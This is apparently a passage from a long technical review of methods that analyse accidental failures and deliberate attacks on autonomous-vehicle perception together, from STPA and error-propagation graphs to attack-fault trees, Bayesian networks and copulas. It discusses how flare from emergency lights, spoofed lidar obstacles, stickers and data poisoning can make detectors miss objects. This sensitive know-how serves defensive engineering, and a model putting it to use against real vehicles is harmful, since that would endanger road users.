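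This is convenient, but it makes the ASIL depend partly on how easy an attack is. Li and colleagues give the false lidar obstacle a total of 14 points for time, knowledge, expertise, opportunity and equipment, the lowest total that counts as medium feasibility. With one point fewer, feasibility would be high and the result would be ASIL D. The total also includes an expertise score of 2, although their scale has no value between 0 and 3. Severity is a separate problem because it is the highest of the safety, financial, operational and privacy ratings, so a theft of personal data that could not injure anyone might receive ASIL D.

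The more useful results come from the tree and the constraints. The safety constraints require the car to reduce delays in its data traffic, but the security constraints require encryption, authentication and intrusion detection, which add delay. Li and colleagues found six conflicts between these requirements. If the safety and security teams had worked separately, each could have approved its own requirements without noticing the conflicts. Li and colleagues also describe a scenario involving both car and driver, in which the display wrongly shows that the assistance system is working, the driver relies on the system to brake, and neither reacts to the obstacle.

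They did not carry out a separate HARA and TARA of the same vehicle, so they cannot show what separate analyses would have missed. They compare their method with FMEA, attack trees and others only in a table of features, without testing them. The method also leaves out insufficiencies, such as a detector's sensitivity to flare, because its accidental branch covers only failures as ISO 26262 defines them. *A fusion safety and security analysis framework for intelligent and connected vehicles* addresses this by analysing functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity together, which most current methods treat independently.

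### When one error leads to the next

A tree shows that an error could reach the brakes, but the analyst has to judge whether it would. For attacks on sensors, *SoK*, a 2025 survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, gives conditions for judging this. It reviews 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones and arranges the attacks in a "system error propagation graph".

The graph links attacks, component errors, and physical consequences such as collisions. Each arrow gives a condition that must hold for one to lead to the next. Each error has attributes, including how precisely the attacker controls it, how continuously it lasts from frame to frame, and how close its effect is to the car.

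| Step | Condition |
|---|---|
| Error in one sensor's results → error in the fused results | That sensor dominates the fusion, or the other sensor is wrong too |
| Detection error → tracking error | The error affects several frames, though not necessarily all, and changes over time |
| Detection or tracking error → prediction error | The error occurs reliably in every frame and changes over time |
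| Prediction error, missed sign or delay → planning error | The road layout or traffic makes the error matter |
| Planning error → hard braking or collision | The error concerns something close to the car, and the car is moving |

Some steps need two errors at once. If a car fuses camera and lidar, an object disappears from the fused list only if both sensors miss it. An ordinary graph with one arrow from each sensor would wrongly show that either miss is enough. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow a single arrow to start from several errors. The arrow shows that both errors are necessary, but not how likely they are to occur together.

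Sensor fusion is also the largest gap in the evidence on attacks. Only 4 of the 59 object-detection or localization attacks in the survey were tested against fused sensors. The others show that a detector can fail, but in a car with a second sensor, that sensor might have compensated for the failure.

Duration also matters because trackers tolerate occasional misses, so an attacker who wants to hide an object has to suppress it in frame after frame. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which misleading a prediction network for six frames was much harder than for one. Distance adds another difficulty. Only objects close to the car force an emergency reaction, and close objects fill more of the image, which makes them harder to hide or fake. Tracking and prediction can partly remove this difficulty, because a false moving object at medium distance may cause the prediction software to forecast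 a conflict close to the car and make it brake unnecessarily.

Tests on research prototypes can make risk look higher or lower than it is, because real driving software contains rules that simple pipelines omit. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, uses its neural network for prediction only when an object is near and the road has no clear lane markings. It may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving, so an attack that relies on a parked car's predicted path could fail against Apollo.

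The same conditions apply to accidents, although Zhang and colleagues studied only attacks. In one experiment, they changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle". After half a second, the tracker had discarded the original car and its history, and the prediction for it disappeared. In another, they delayed the lidar data by one second, and the fused detector missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Without an attacker, a confusing paint scheme could cause the first error and an overloaded computer could cause the second. Both experiments used recorded driving data and one set of software, and neither involved a moving car.

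Fifteen researchers in vehicle security each checked a graph of a paper they had written or knew well. Together, the graphs covered 13 categories of attack. At least 90 per cent of the researchers rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six criteria, but only 53 per cent were satisfied with how the graphs represent uncertainty. These results suggest that the graphs describe the published attacks accurately, but they don't show whether the same attacks would work on a production car.

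### When one network perceives and plans

Zhang and colleagues assume that perception, prediction and planning are separate modules, and they exclude end-to-end driving, in which developers train the whole chain together. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adapts STPA to modular end-to-end systems, which keep recognisable parts with explicit interfaces. It does not cover monolithic systems, in which a single model turns sensor data directly into driving commands.

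Kou and colleagues divide an end-to-end model into perception, navigation, and prediction and planning, whereas ordinary STPA would draw the whole system as a single controller between the cameras and the brakes. They look for unsafe actions within and between these parts. They also extend the analysis to the system's development, from gathering scenarios and preparing data to training, verification and deployment. In their case study, a Level 3 function for motorways, one unsafe action is omitting high-contrast tunnel entrances from the training scenes. Another is training a perception module that detects small objects on the road poorly, which they trace to too few examples, poor labels or an unsuitable network design.

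Kou and colleagues say that traditional STPA would have missed most of these actions. Eleven of their 14 examples do come from before deployment, but they did not run a traditional analysis for comparison, and such an analysis usually covers a system in operation. They also stretch the idea of a control action. Leaving tunnel entrances out of the data is something a developer does, but they also count poor detection of small objects, which is a result of training.

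Kou and colleagues analyse only safety, but the extension to development is also valuable for security because data poisoning enters through data preparation. An analyst could treat "accept these images into the training set" as a control action and ask who can issue it and what feedback would reveal a bad decision.

A monolithic network has no separate modules to analyse. The analyst can still name the car's unsafe actions and examine how the developers chose the data, but may be unable to trace the steps in between. If the car does not brake for a police car, there may be no object list to show whether the network missed the police car or recognised it but still did not command braking. The first error calls for better training images, the second for a change to the driving behaviour the network learned.

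One reply is that STPA does not require seeing inside the controller. Leveson's method also covers human drivers, whose process models are just as hidden, and analysts respond by giving drivers better feedback or limiting the effects of their errors. Kou and colleagues propose monitors for the car's motion, its perception and its planned path, with responses ranging from asking the driver to take over to switching the system off. In a monolithic system, the perception monitor might have nothing to check. An independent emergency brake with its own sensor would still work, unless flare or an attacker defeated both it and the main system.

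### The emergency-light case, traced back from the brakes

Li and colleagues list "no braking when the obstacle is too close" among the unsafe actions but do not draw a tree for it. The table below applies the method to the emergency lights that disturbed detectors in the PaniCar study. Each row explains the one above it.

| Event | What brings it about |
|---|---|
| The car hits a parked police car | The car does not brake in time AND the driver does not brake in time |
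| The car does not brake in time | The planner has no parked vehicle in its process model, or receives it too late, OR the brakes do not carry out the command |
| The planner lacks the vehicle | The camera path loses it AND no other sensor supplies it |
| The camera path loses it | The detector's score stays below the threshold for longer than the tracker keeps a lost object |
| The score falls | Flare covers the vehicle AND the network is sensitive to flare |
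| Flare covers the vehicle | Police officers have their lights on OR someone operates similar lights to cause an error |

The accident and the attack differ only in the last row. Every protection in the rows above, whether a more robust network, a second sensor or a driver watching the road, works against both.

In Li and colleagues' own tree, the two causes would separate much earlier. The police lights would have to go under "accidental failure", and the attacker's lights would probably go under "denial of service", the category they use for blinding a lidar. The network's sensitivity to flare, which both branches depend on, would then appear twice or not at all. Adding an entry for insufficiencies above the split would solve this.

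The table also shows which measurements are missing. In the PaniCar tests, one detector's confidence was below 0.4 in 20 per cent of frames with red-and-blue lights, and in another recording the confidence fluctuated about 1.3 times per second. If the low scores came in a single run per cycle, each run would last about 0.15 seconds. The tracker in Zhang and colleagues' experiment took half a second to discard a car, so on these figures, which come from different systems, it would keep the car through each run. A higher confidence threshold or a tracker that discards cars sooner could change that result, and only experiments with the whole car can show whether the car would be lost.

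"Braking too late" should also have its own tree. NHTSA found that automatic emergency braking intervened in about half of the 16 Tesla crashes, and an analysis of "no braking" alone would miss those crashes.

Requiring both sensors to miss a vehicle before a hazard occurs may offer less protection than it seems to. If a car's software routinely disregards stationary objects that its radar reports, the radar condition is always met, and losing the vehicle from the camera path is enough to cause the hazard. An analyst would probably notice this by asking what feedback the planner receives about stationary vehicles, but not by assuming that the two sensors are independent.

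Working back from the brakes also produces constraints outside the network. Suppose the detector reliably finds a police car with its lights on only within 30 metres. If the approaching car needs half a second to react and then slows by 8 metres per second every second, it can stop in that distance from about 65 kilometres per hour. At 108 kilometres per hour it needs about 70 metres. The engineers can limit the speed, extend the detection range or add a sensor. Driving at 65 on a fast motorway is itself dangerous, so the calculation mainly gives the perception team a target for detection range, which is the same whether the police or an attacker switched on the lights.

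### Effort, judgement and missing numbers

STPA takes a lot of work. Li and colleagues rate the complexity of their method as high, and Kou and colleagues rate the cost and time of UniSTPA as high. Zhong and colleagues cite Wong and others, who say that control structures are hard to draw and that this is an obstacle to wider use. But carmakers can reuse much of the work, since the braking loop changes little between car models and the same lidar subtree can be used for several unsafe actions.

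Zhong and colleagues also limit the work by rating each unsafe action for severity, exposure and controllability before looking for its causes, so that analysts pursue only the important ones. This suits accidents, but the exposure rating could remove rare scenarios that an attacker can stage. Severity and controllability would be safer filters in a joint analysis.

The results depend on who draws the diagram. An analyst who leaves out the tracker will find no tracking errors, and one who doesn't know about flare will not include it. Li and colleagues accept that different teams may rate the same scenario differently and offer their matrix only as a reference. Zhang and colleagues had two experts draw each graph independently and reconcile the differences, a sensible safeguard that doubles the labour. They also had language models generate graphs, and between 65 and 70 per cent of these were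 free of errors, which is good enough for first drafts that an expert then checks. Neither safeguard would catch a cause that everyone overlooks, though a constraint on the car's speed would still limit the damage.

The most serious objection to STPA is that it gives no probabilities. Its table for the emergency lights combines three rows with an AND, and a manufacturer choosing between a better network and a second sensor needs to know how often each condition holds. Supporters can answer that invented numbers for attackers would be worse than none, and that a constraint is worth enforcing before anyone knows the exact frequency. That answer is good enough for designing a car but not for showing that its remaining risk is acceptable. The ratings that Li and colleagues add don't solve this problem, because they are ordinal scores, not frequencies. Kou and colleagues leave quantitative methods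 to future work, but they cite work by Liu and others that combines STPA-SafeSec with a Bayesian network, a diagram of events and their conditional probabilities.

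## The case for calculating how accidents and attacks depend on each other

Supporters of probabilistic analysis want to add frequencies to diagrams of causes so that manufacturers can compare repairs. To cover accidents and attacks together, they have to account for events that share a cause, because multiplying the separate probabilities of such events gives the wrong joint probability.

For any two events A and B,

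P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B given A)

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 obstacle in 100. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same obstacle 1 time in 10,000. But if spray from a lorry covers both sensors, so that the lidar misses half of the obstacles the camera misses, they both miss 1 in 200. That is 50 times as many, even though each sensor's own miss rate is the same. Attack-fault trees, Bayesian networks and copulas are three ways to include this dependence in a calculation.

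### Attack-fault trees

An attack-fault tree merges a fault tree with an attack tree. *Integrating Attack-Fault Trees in the ODE Metamodel*, by Grechi, de Oliveira and colleagues, explains that if the attacker's goal is also an event in the fault tree, engineers can attach the attack tree to that event through an OR gate. The event "the detector loses the parked car" could then result from either an ordinary police light or an attacker's lamps.

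For two independent inputs with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the gates work like this:

- AND gate: p₁ · p₂
- OR gate in a fault tree: p₁ + p₂ − p₁ · p₂
- OR gate in an attack tree: the larger of p₁ and p₂

Kolb and colleagues point out that fault trees and attack trees use different rules for OR. If two attack paths would each succeed 30 per cent of the time, the fault-tree rule gives 51 per cent and the attack-tree rule gives 30. The fault-tree rule is right if both paths are tried, while the attack-tree rule is right if an attacker picks the best path and tries it once.

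In a merged tree, the analyst has to choose a rule for gates that combine an accident with an attack. Suppose glare hides the parked car in 1 of 1,000 approaches and an attack hides it in 40 per cent of attempts. The result is about 40 per cent under either rule, so the accident barely affects it. The two inputs are also in different units, since the first is a rate per ordinary approach and the second is a rate per attack attempt.

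Trees handle a shared cause well if the analyst draws it only once. Grechi, de Oliveira and colleagues, in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-Analysis using Component Attack Fault Trees*, give each component its own small tree and let several paths start from the same basic event. They illustrate this with a controller that has two redundant processors and one power supply. Suppose each processor fails with probability 1 in 100 and the supply with probability 1 in 1,000. An analyst who lists the supply separately under each processor, and treats the two entries as independent, gets about 1.2 controller failures in 10,000. Counting the supply once gives about 11 in 10,000. The detector's sensitivity to flare should also be counted once, because the accidental and attack branches share it.

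More elaborate attack-fault trees add gates for events that must happen in a certain order and include a profile of the attacker's resources and skills. Kolb and colleagues explain that these trees let analysts calculate how likely an attack is to succeed within a given budget, which is more informative than a single probability for all attackers. The largest example they found of this method was an oil pipeline with 24 gates.

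Basic events still don't represent perception failures well, because each one either happens or does not, while sensitivity to flare varies by degree. For example, a detector may lose a car in one frame out of five.

### Bayesian networks

In a Bayesian network, each node is a variable and each arrow runs from a variable to one that depends on it. The arrows may not form a loop. Every node has a table that gives the probability of its values for each combination of values of the nodes pointing to it, which are called its parents. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete situation:

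P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ given its parents) · P(x₂ given its parents) · … · P(xₙ given its parents)

An AND gate is a special case whose table contains 1 if both parents have occurred and 0 otherwise. Kolb and colleagues therefore describe fault trees and attack trees as special cases of Bayesian networks. This helps with perception because the analyst can replace the 1 with 0.4 to represent a condition that makes the detector fail in 40 per cent of cases.

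Dai (2025), in *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, converted a fault tree for failed object detection into a Bayesian network and used it to infer the causes of a failure. Given a failure, the probability of adverse weather was 45.76 per cent and that of occlusion, where something hides part of the object, was 58.72 per cent. These add up to more than 100 per cent because both can occur at once, as when a pedestrian is half hidden in the rain.

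These figures are useful for deciding which accidents to prevent first, but they can mislead a security analyst. A condition may be present in most failures just because it is common on the road. An attacker instead wants to know how often the detector fails when the condition is present. Dai's safety study does not consider attackers.

Dai also applied the method to collisions and put the contribution of perception failures at 46.06 FIT (failures per billion hours). Reliability engineers use this unit for electronic parts that fail at a steady rate. It is poorly suited to a detector, which may work for weeks and then miss every car in one badly lit tunnel.

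Qi Liu and others included attacks in the calculation by combining an improved version of STPA-SafeSec with the STRIDE checklist and a Bayesian network. Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security*, describe the aim as better quantitative risk assessment for connected automated vehicles. The combination makes sense in principle, because STPA identifies causes that an analyst might otherwise overlook and the Bayesian network supplies the missing probabilities. However, Li, Liu and Li, two of whom also worked on the earlier method, list it among those that overlay a safety analysis and a security analysis without modelling how one affects the other.

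Bayesian networks as such do not have that limitation. An analyst can couple an accidental miss and a deliberate one by drawing "sensitivity to flare" as a parent of both. If the analyst leaves out either arrow, the two are not coupled, and the calculation will not reveal the omission.

### One weakness with two miss rates

The numbers in this example are invented. In 1 of every 1,000 approaches a car makes to an obstacle, a triggering condition is present, such as flashing lights beside the obstacle. The detector misses the obstacle in 40 per cent of those approaches and in 1 in 10,000 of the others. The Bayesian network has two nodes, "condition" and "miss", with one arrow between them.

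If the condition occurs only by chance, the miss rate is

0.001 · 0.4 + 0.999 · 0.0001 = 0.0004 + 0.0000999 ≈ 0.0005

or about 5 in 10,000 approaches. An attacker who creates the condition raises its probability from 0.001 to 1, and the miss rate becomes 40 per cent. That is 800 times as high, although the detector and its table are the same as before.

Now suppose the developers retrain the detector so that it misses 4 per cent of obstacles when the condition is present, instead of 40.

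| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate by chance | 5.0 in 10,000 | 1.4 in 10,000 |
| Miss rate when an attacker creates the condition | 40% | 4% |
| Share of chance misses that involve the condition | 80% | 29% |

The attacker's rate falls by 90 per cent and the chance rate by 72 per cent. The chance rate falls less because the fix does not reduce ordinary misses, which now make up most of those that remain. A further improvement of the same kind would still lower the attacker's rate but would hardly change the chance rate.

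Other measures lower the chance rate without changing the attacker's rate. If the manufacturer halved how often the car met the condition by keeping it off some roads at night, the chance rate would fall from 5 to 3 in 10,000, but the attacker's rate would stay at 40 per cent. Eliminating every ordinary miss would reduce the chance rate to 4 in 10,000, again with no effect on the attacker's rate. In either case, a safety team could report real progress although security had not improved.

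The table is also too optimistic about attacks, because it contains only one condition. Suppose there is another, present in 1 of 10 million approaches, in which the detector misses 90 per cent of obstacles. It would raise the chance rate by about 0.02 per cent, and no test drive would reveal it. An attacker who discovered it would prefer it even before the fix, and the fix would not affect it. In general,

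- the chance miss rate is the sum, over all conditions, of P(condition) · P(miss given condition)
- the attacker's miss rate is the largest P(miss given condition) among the conditions that the attacker knows and can create

This is again the difference between the two OR gates. Safety engineers can ignore a sufficiently rare condition because it adds very little to their sum, but security engineers cannot, since their formula does not include rarity.

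Even a 4 per cent miss rate may be a lot. An attacker who leaves the lights beside a road where 100 cars pass can expect four misses. If the misses were independent, the chance of at least one would be 98 per cent. Cars that run the same detector and pass the same lights do not miss independently. The expected number would still be four, but all 100 cars might miss the obstacle, or none might.

### Copulas

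Analysts often know how likely each of two failures is but not how the two are related. A copula is a function that turns the separate probabilities into a joint one. According to Sklar's theorem, any joint distribution H can be written as

H(x, y) = C(F(x), G(y))

Here F(x) could be the probability that one failure has happened by time x, and G(y) the probability that the other has happened by time y. C is the copula. An engineer can model each failure alone and choose C afterwards. If u and v are the two probabilities, independence means C(u, v) = u · v. Whatever the relationship between the failures, C is at most the smaller of u and v, and at least the larger of u + v − 1 and zero.

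One common choice, the Clayton copula, has a parameter θ that sets the strength of the dependence:

C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ)

Take two failures with a probability of 1 per cent each. If they are independent, they coincide in 0.01 per cent of cases. With θ = 1, the formula gives

(100 + 100 − 1)^(−1) = 1/199 ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5 per cent, which is 50 times as often. Once one of the two has happened, the chance of the other is about one half instead of 1 in 100. A θ of only 0.1 already gives 0.043 per cent, more than four times the value for independence.

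The choice of copula matters as much as the parameter. The Clayton copula has strong lower-tail dependence, which here means that early or improbable failures tend to occur together. The Frank copula has no such dependence. With the same overall rank correlation as the Clayton copula at θ = 1, it gives the same two failures a joint probability of about 0.03 per cent, one-fifteenth of the Clayton figure. Both copulas could fit ordinary records about equally well, because those records contain few rare events.

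Dependence between the two failures increases the danger if the car is safe as long as one of two sensors works. It reduces the danger if either failure alone is enough for a crash, because dependence makes the two failures happen on the same trip more often. The probability of at least one failure is u + v − C(u, v), which in the example is 1.99 per cent if the failures are independent and about 1.5 per cent with the Clayton copula.

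### Hardware faults and cyberattacks in one copula

Li and colleagues used copulas to connect random hardware faults with cyberattacks on a driver-assistance device. They model the hardware with the Weibull distribution, in which the probability of a fault by time t is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/λ)^K)

The parameter λ sets the time scale, and K sets the phase of the device's life. When K is below 1, the fault rate falls over time, as happens when early defects show up in new parts. When K is 1, the rate is constant, and when K is above 1, it rises as the parts wear out. The researchers took the device's average service life of 12.5 years from its manual and related documents, and tested K at 0.5, 1 and 3.

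In the model, attacks become more frequent over time, with 1.2 · t^1.1 attempts per hour at time t. The chance that an attempt succeeds rises with the number of attempts so far, up to a limit. Once the manufacturer releases a patch, both the attempt rate and the chance of success decline exponentially. The copula then joins the probabilities of a hardware fault and of a successful attack by time t.

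The table gives the results for the early-defect phase (K = 0.5) after 200 hours. By then the probability of a hardware fault is 5.9 per cent and the probability of a successful attack is 44.1 per cent. If the two are independent, the probability that both have happened is 2.6 per cent.

| Copula family | Dependence it can represent | Both failures, strong positive dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Positive or negative | 5.4% at ρ = 0.65 |
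| t | Positive or negative, with joint extremes in both tails | 13.3% at ρ = 0.65, from a higher starting point |
| Gumbel | Positive only, strongest in the upper tail | 5.9% at θ = 5 |
| Frank | Positive or negative, no marked tails | 4.2% at θ = 2.5 |
| Clayton | Positive only, strongest in the lower tail | 5.5% at θ = 1 |

The value for the t copula is not comparable with the others because the calculation became unstable at low probabilities, so Li and colleagues assumed an initial hardware-fault probability of 10 per cent. In the other families, dependence at most slightly more than doubles the joint probability, because an attack is already likely and the joint probability cannot exceed the hardware fault's 5.9 per cent. With negative dependence, the joint probability under the normal copula falls to 0.2 per cent at ρ = −0.65. Li and colleagues suggest this could happen if, for example,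 an attack makes the car switch to a backup system and so prevents a fault.

An earlier patch lowers the joint probability at every later time. With the normal copula, delaying the patch from hour 24 to hour 48 doubled the joint probability at hour 200. The delay mattered less with the Gumbel and Clayton copulas, for which the researchers had chosen stronger dependence. This is because, when almost every hardware fault coincides with a successful attack, the joint probability is near the ceiling set by the number of faults, which a security patch does not change in the model.

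The inputs are less reliable than the mathematics. Li and colleagues based the attack rate on a hacking contest in which 48 teams attacked 16 driver-assistance systems. The contest recorded 161,559 attacks in the first 56 hours, or about 10,000 per system, whereas the formula gives about 2,700 over the same time. No team succeeded, so the researchers had to assume an initial success probability, and chose 3 in 100,000. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, 161,559 failures would give 95 per cent confidence that the true probability was below about 1.9 in 100,000. Real attempts do not meet those conditions, so this check is rough, but it suggests that the 44 per cent is too high for this device.

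### Which interactions the tools can represent

Kolb and colleagues tested 14 formal methods against the four kinds of interaction between safety and security. Attack-fault trees and Bayesian networks were among the five that could represent all four. The survey does not include copulas, so the last column of this table follows from the formulas above.

| Interaction | Attack-fault tree | Bayesian network | Copula |
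|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependency | A special gate makes one event follow automatically from another | A high probability of one event if the other has happened | Only as a strong association, without a direction |
| Mutual reinforcement | An AND gate, so that both events are necessary for harm | A high probability of harm only if both events have happened | Gives the probability of both events but does not include the harm |
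| Antagonism | Two linked basic events, of which one rules out the other | A shared parent that makes one event likelier and the other less likely | Negative dependence, though not with Clayton or Gumbel |
| Independence | Basic events are independent by assumption | No arrows that connect the events | C(u, v) = u · v |

Antagonism is hard to represent in an attack-fault tree because there is no NOT gate. Kolb and colleagues use two basic events for a door that is either locked or unlocked, and set the probability of one to zero when the other occurs, which they call "somewhat artificial". A Bayesian network handles the same case easily and can also represent partial effects. For example, an analyst could make "adversarial training" a parent of both "miss on an ordinary image" and "miss under attack", with probability tables in which the training makes the first slightly more likely and the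 second much less likely.

A method that can represent an interaction may not help anyone find or measure it. Kolb and colleagues conclude that none of the 14 methods introduces new constructs or measures for interactions. Most of the examples were small, and the Bayesian example, also of a pipeline, had 16 nodes.

### Hardware faults, detector errors and causes

Whether a detector misses a car depends on the scene and not on the detector's age, so the Weibull distribution does not describe the insufficiencies that matter in camera perception. A copula study built on it therefore cannot show how strongly accidental and deliberate misses are related. The study also assumes that the patch arrives at 60 hours at the latest, but retraining and retesting a detector would normally take much longer, and an object that an attacker has left beside the road stays there in the meantime.

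Supporters can reply that Sklar's theorem holds for any two probabilities, so engineers could apply it to a camera miss and a lidar miss in the same encounter instead of a hardware fault and a cyberattack. This seems to be the better use of copulas for perception, because the car is in danger when both sensors fail together.

The more basic difficulty is that a copula describes association, not cause. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure how much one variable influences another. Suppose faults and successful attacks coincide unusually often. Attacks may be damaging the hardware, faults may be disabling the defences, or an overheated computer may be causing both. The same copula fits all three cases, but a security patch would prevent hardware faults only if attacks were causing them. The copula model cannot represent that case properly, because in the model the patch never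 reduces the number of hardware faults.

To represent influence more closely, Li and colleagues added a second model in which each failure changes the probability of the other. By hour 200, with the normal copula at ρ = 0.39, attacks raised the probability of a hardware fault from 20.18 to 20.32 per cent, and faults raised the probability of a successful attack from 33.0 to 40.9 per cent. The researchers chose the starting fault probability of 20 per cent and the factors that set the size of both effects, so these numbers illustrate the model and are not findings about cars. They also report that the model behaves erratically when dependence is strong or the patch comes late.

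Bayesian networks have a milder form of this problem. An arrow can stand for a cause, but two networks with opposite arrows may fit the same records equally well. An experiment can show which direction is right. PaniCar did this by switching on the emergency lights partway through a recording. Observing crashes near police cars could not have settled the direction, because darkness, parked vehicles and distracted drivers occur in the same places.

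### When an attacker chooses the moment

The strongest doubt is whether attacks have a probability in the same sense as accidents. Engineers can count how often low sun dazzles a camera, but the chance that somebody sets up lamps beside a particular road tonight depends on that person's plans, on what other people have published and on whether the last attempt worked. A fix may even raise the rate of some attacks, if attackers move to conditions that the developers have not yet addressed.

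Attackers can also choose to strike when the conditions they need coincide, so those conditions can't be treated as independent during an attack. Suppose a sticker hides a sign only in low sun and on a wet road, conditions that hold 1 per cent and 2 per cent of the time. If they are independent, they coincide in 1 of 5,000 approaches. An analyst who relied on that figure might dismiss the attack, even though an attacker could wait for a wet evening with low sun. Kolb and colleagues report an argument that an attack is very unlikely to cause a disruption if it works only together with several improbable, independent events. That argument holds for an attacker who strikes at random, but not for one who waits for the right conditions.

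The same objection applies to a carefully built model of accidents. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, simulate a car that moves between eight states, defined by whether it is fast or slow, at an intersection or between intersections, and braking for a hazard or not. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars change state, and they model how long a perception system overlooks a hazard. In fast driving between intersections, an overlooked hazard lasts 0.8 seconds on average before the car either detects it late or crashes. They treat hazards as random events outside the car's control, which is reasonable for accidents, but an attacker would try to make the hazard and the oversight happen together.

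Supporters of calculation have two good replies. The first is that the decision may not require knowing how often attacks happen. In the invented example, attacks would cause as many misses as chance only if someone staged the condition in about 1 of 800 approaches. That would be an enormous campaign, so a manufacturer could conclude, without knowing the true rate, that chance causes most of the misses across its fleet. The calculation would not show where the attacks happen, however, and a few misses caused deliberately at one dangerous junction could do more harm than many scattered ones.

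The other reply is to leave the attacker's intentions out of the model and calculate only what happens if someone attacks. The 40 per cent in the example is a probability of this kind. It depends on the detector and the scene, and engineers can measure it by staging the condition. Analysts can treat the attacker's resources the same way, by reporting the highest miss rate someone could achieve with a given budget.

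One model can therefore cover both accidents and attacks, but their miss rates are on different scales. The same table of conditional probabilities can produce a miss rate per approach for accidents and a miss rate per attempt for attacks, and engineers should report the two side by side. Adding them requires the frequency of attacks, and if nobody has measured that, the total is no better than a guess. Two separate rates cannot rank every repair, because one repair may reduce accidental misses more while another reduces misses under attack more. A manager then has to choose between them, but can see the trade-off, which a total based on a guessed attack frequency would hide.

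### The data that the calculation needs

Li and colleagues found no data set that records cyberattacks and functional faults in the same component at the same time. Such records would be hard to collect because successful attacks on cars are rare and companies may not publish them. Other measurements would be more useful for camera perception and much easier to obtain.

Engineers would need the detector's miss rate in each triggering condition and how often each condition occurs. Popov and colleagues expect car companies to have the driving data already, because many collect it on a large scale. Rare events are a problem even in large datasets. One of the rates in their model, for fast cars that begin to brake at an intersection, is based on two observations.

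Staged tests let engineers study a rare condition without waiting for it to occur naturally. In the invented example, they would need about 75 staged approaches without a miss to be 95 per cent confident that the repaired detector misses no more than 4 per cent of obstacles in that condition. They would need about 75,000 ordinary approaches to encounter the condition 75 times.

Engineers would have to record camera and lidar results for the same obstacles to count joint misses. If each sensor misses 1 per cent of obstacles, 10,000 encounters would contain about one joint miss under independence, about three under the Frank copula described above and about 50 under the Clayton copula. That many encounters would be enough to distinguish Clayton from the other two, but not Frank from independence. The recordings should cover bad weather in particular, because dependence measured on clear days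 may not hold in heavy rain.

For attacks, researchers would need records of failed attempts as well as successful ones, with the time, money and knowledge each attempt took. The hacking contest provides some of this, but its teams attacked computers, whereas an attacker beside the road attacks what the camera sees. Testers would also have to search for new conditions after every fix, because the attacker's miss rate is the highest that anyone can find in the repaired system.

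Finally, the worked example uses the same 40 per cent whether a condition occurs by chance or an attacker creates it. This is plausible for flashing lights, because the attacker can use the same lamps as the police. It is much less certain for a printed patch, which has no natural counterpart. A single table covers both accidents and attacks only if the detector fails for the same reason in each.

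## Whether accidental and adversarial failures have the same cause

The emergency lights in the PaniCar study probably disturb a detector in the same way whoever switches them on. It is less clear whether a detector misses a car in the rain for the same reason it misses a car with a sticker on it. If the reason is the same, developers who repair one failure also reduce the other. If not, a joint analysis can still cover both, because the car using the detector makes the same wrong movement, but developers have to plan two repairs. The main arguments on this question date from 2019, when researchers worked mostly with image classifiers, which name the single object in a picture.

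### One boundary between right and wrong answers

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that accidental and adversarial failures share a cause. They treat an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each colour value. The network misclassifies some points in this space. Random noise moves the image to a random nearby point, which may be misclassified, while an attacker looks for the nearest misclassified one. Both kinds of failure therefore depend on where these points lie.

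Suppose the errors near an image fill everything on the far side of a flat boundary, a region called a half-space. Gaussian noise changes each value independently by a random amount with standard deviation s. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is also normally distributed with standard deviation s. If the boundary is at distance d, the noise crosses it with probability Φ(−d/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this probability equal to the measured error rate m and solving for d gives

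d = −s · Φ⁻¹(m)

For m = 1 per cent and s = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(m) is −2.33 and d is about 0.23. The noise typically moves an image by s times the square root of the number of values, which is about 39 for the 224 by 224 image. The nearest error is about 170 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is, although the network classifies 99 of 100 noisy copies correctly. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over the image alters each value by about 15 per cent of one brightness step in an ordinary digital photograph.

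By the same formula, the distance to the nearest error grows slowly as the error rate falls. If developers cut the error rate in noise from 1 per cent to one in a million, a ten-thousandfold safety improvement, the distance grows only from 0.23 to 0.48. An attacker would then need a change about twice as large, which would still be invisible.

### How well the prediction fitted real networks

The formula assumes a flat boundary, which neural networks do not have, so Ford and colleagues tested it on classifiers for CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs). For each test image, they found the noise strength at which the network erred 1 per cent of the time. They then searched for the nearest error and compared its distance with the one the formula predicted. Most images lay close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and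 its nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

After noise of strength 0.08 was added to copies of an ImageNet picture of a panda, the network mistook 0.1 per cent of them for a miniature poodle. That error rate predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246 from the original picture. The researchers found one at 0.189. When they accepted any wrong label, they found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. The prediction counted only poodle errors, so an engineer who tracks one kind of error in noise may badly overestimate the distance to another kind. A search also gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, because it may have missed a closer one.

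A classifier of handwritten digits did not follow the pattern. Adversarial training made it more robust to small changes but did not improve its performance on noisy images.

Part of the argument holds even if the boundary is not flat. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which applies to any classifier. If the network errs on a share m of the noisy copies of an image, and m is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −s · Φ⁻¹(m) of an error. The theorem does not guarantee that the clean image is close to an error, and it does not cover fog or glare, which are not Gaussian noise.

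A defence that Yan and Yin describe, randomized smoothing, turns the same term into a guarantee. The software makes many noisy copies of the input and outputs the class that the network chooses most often. If the network chooses the right class with probability p and the runner-up with probability q, no change shorter than

R = (s/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

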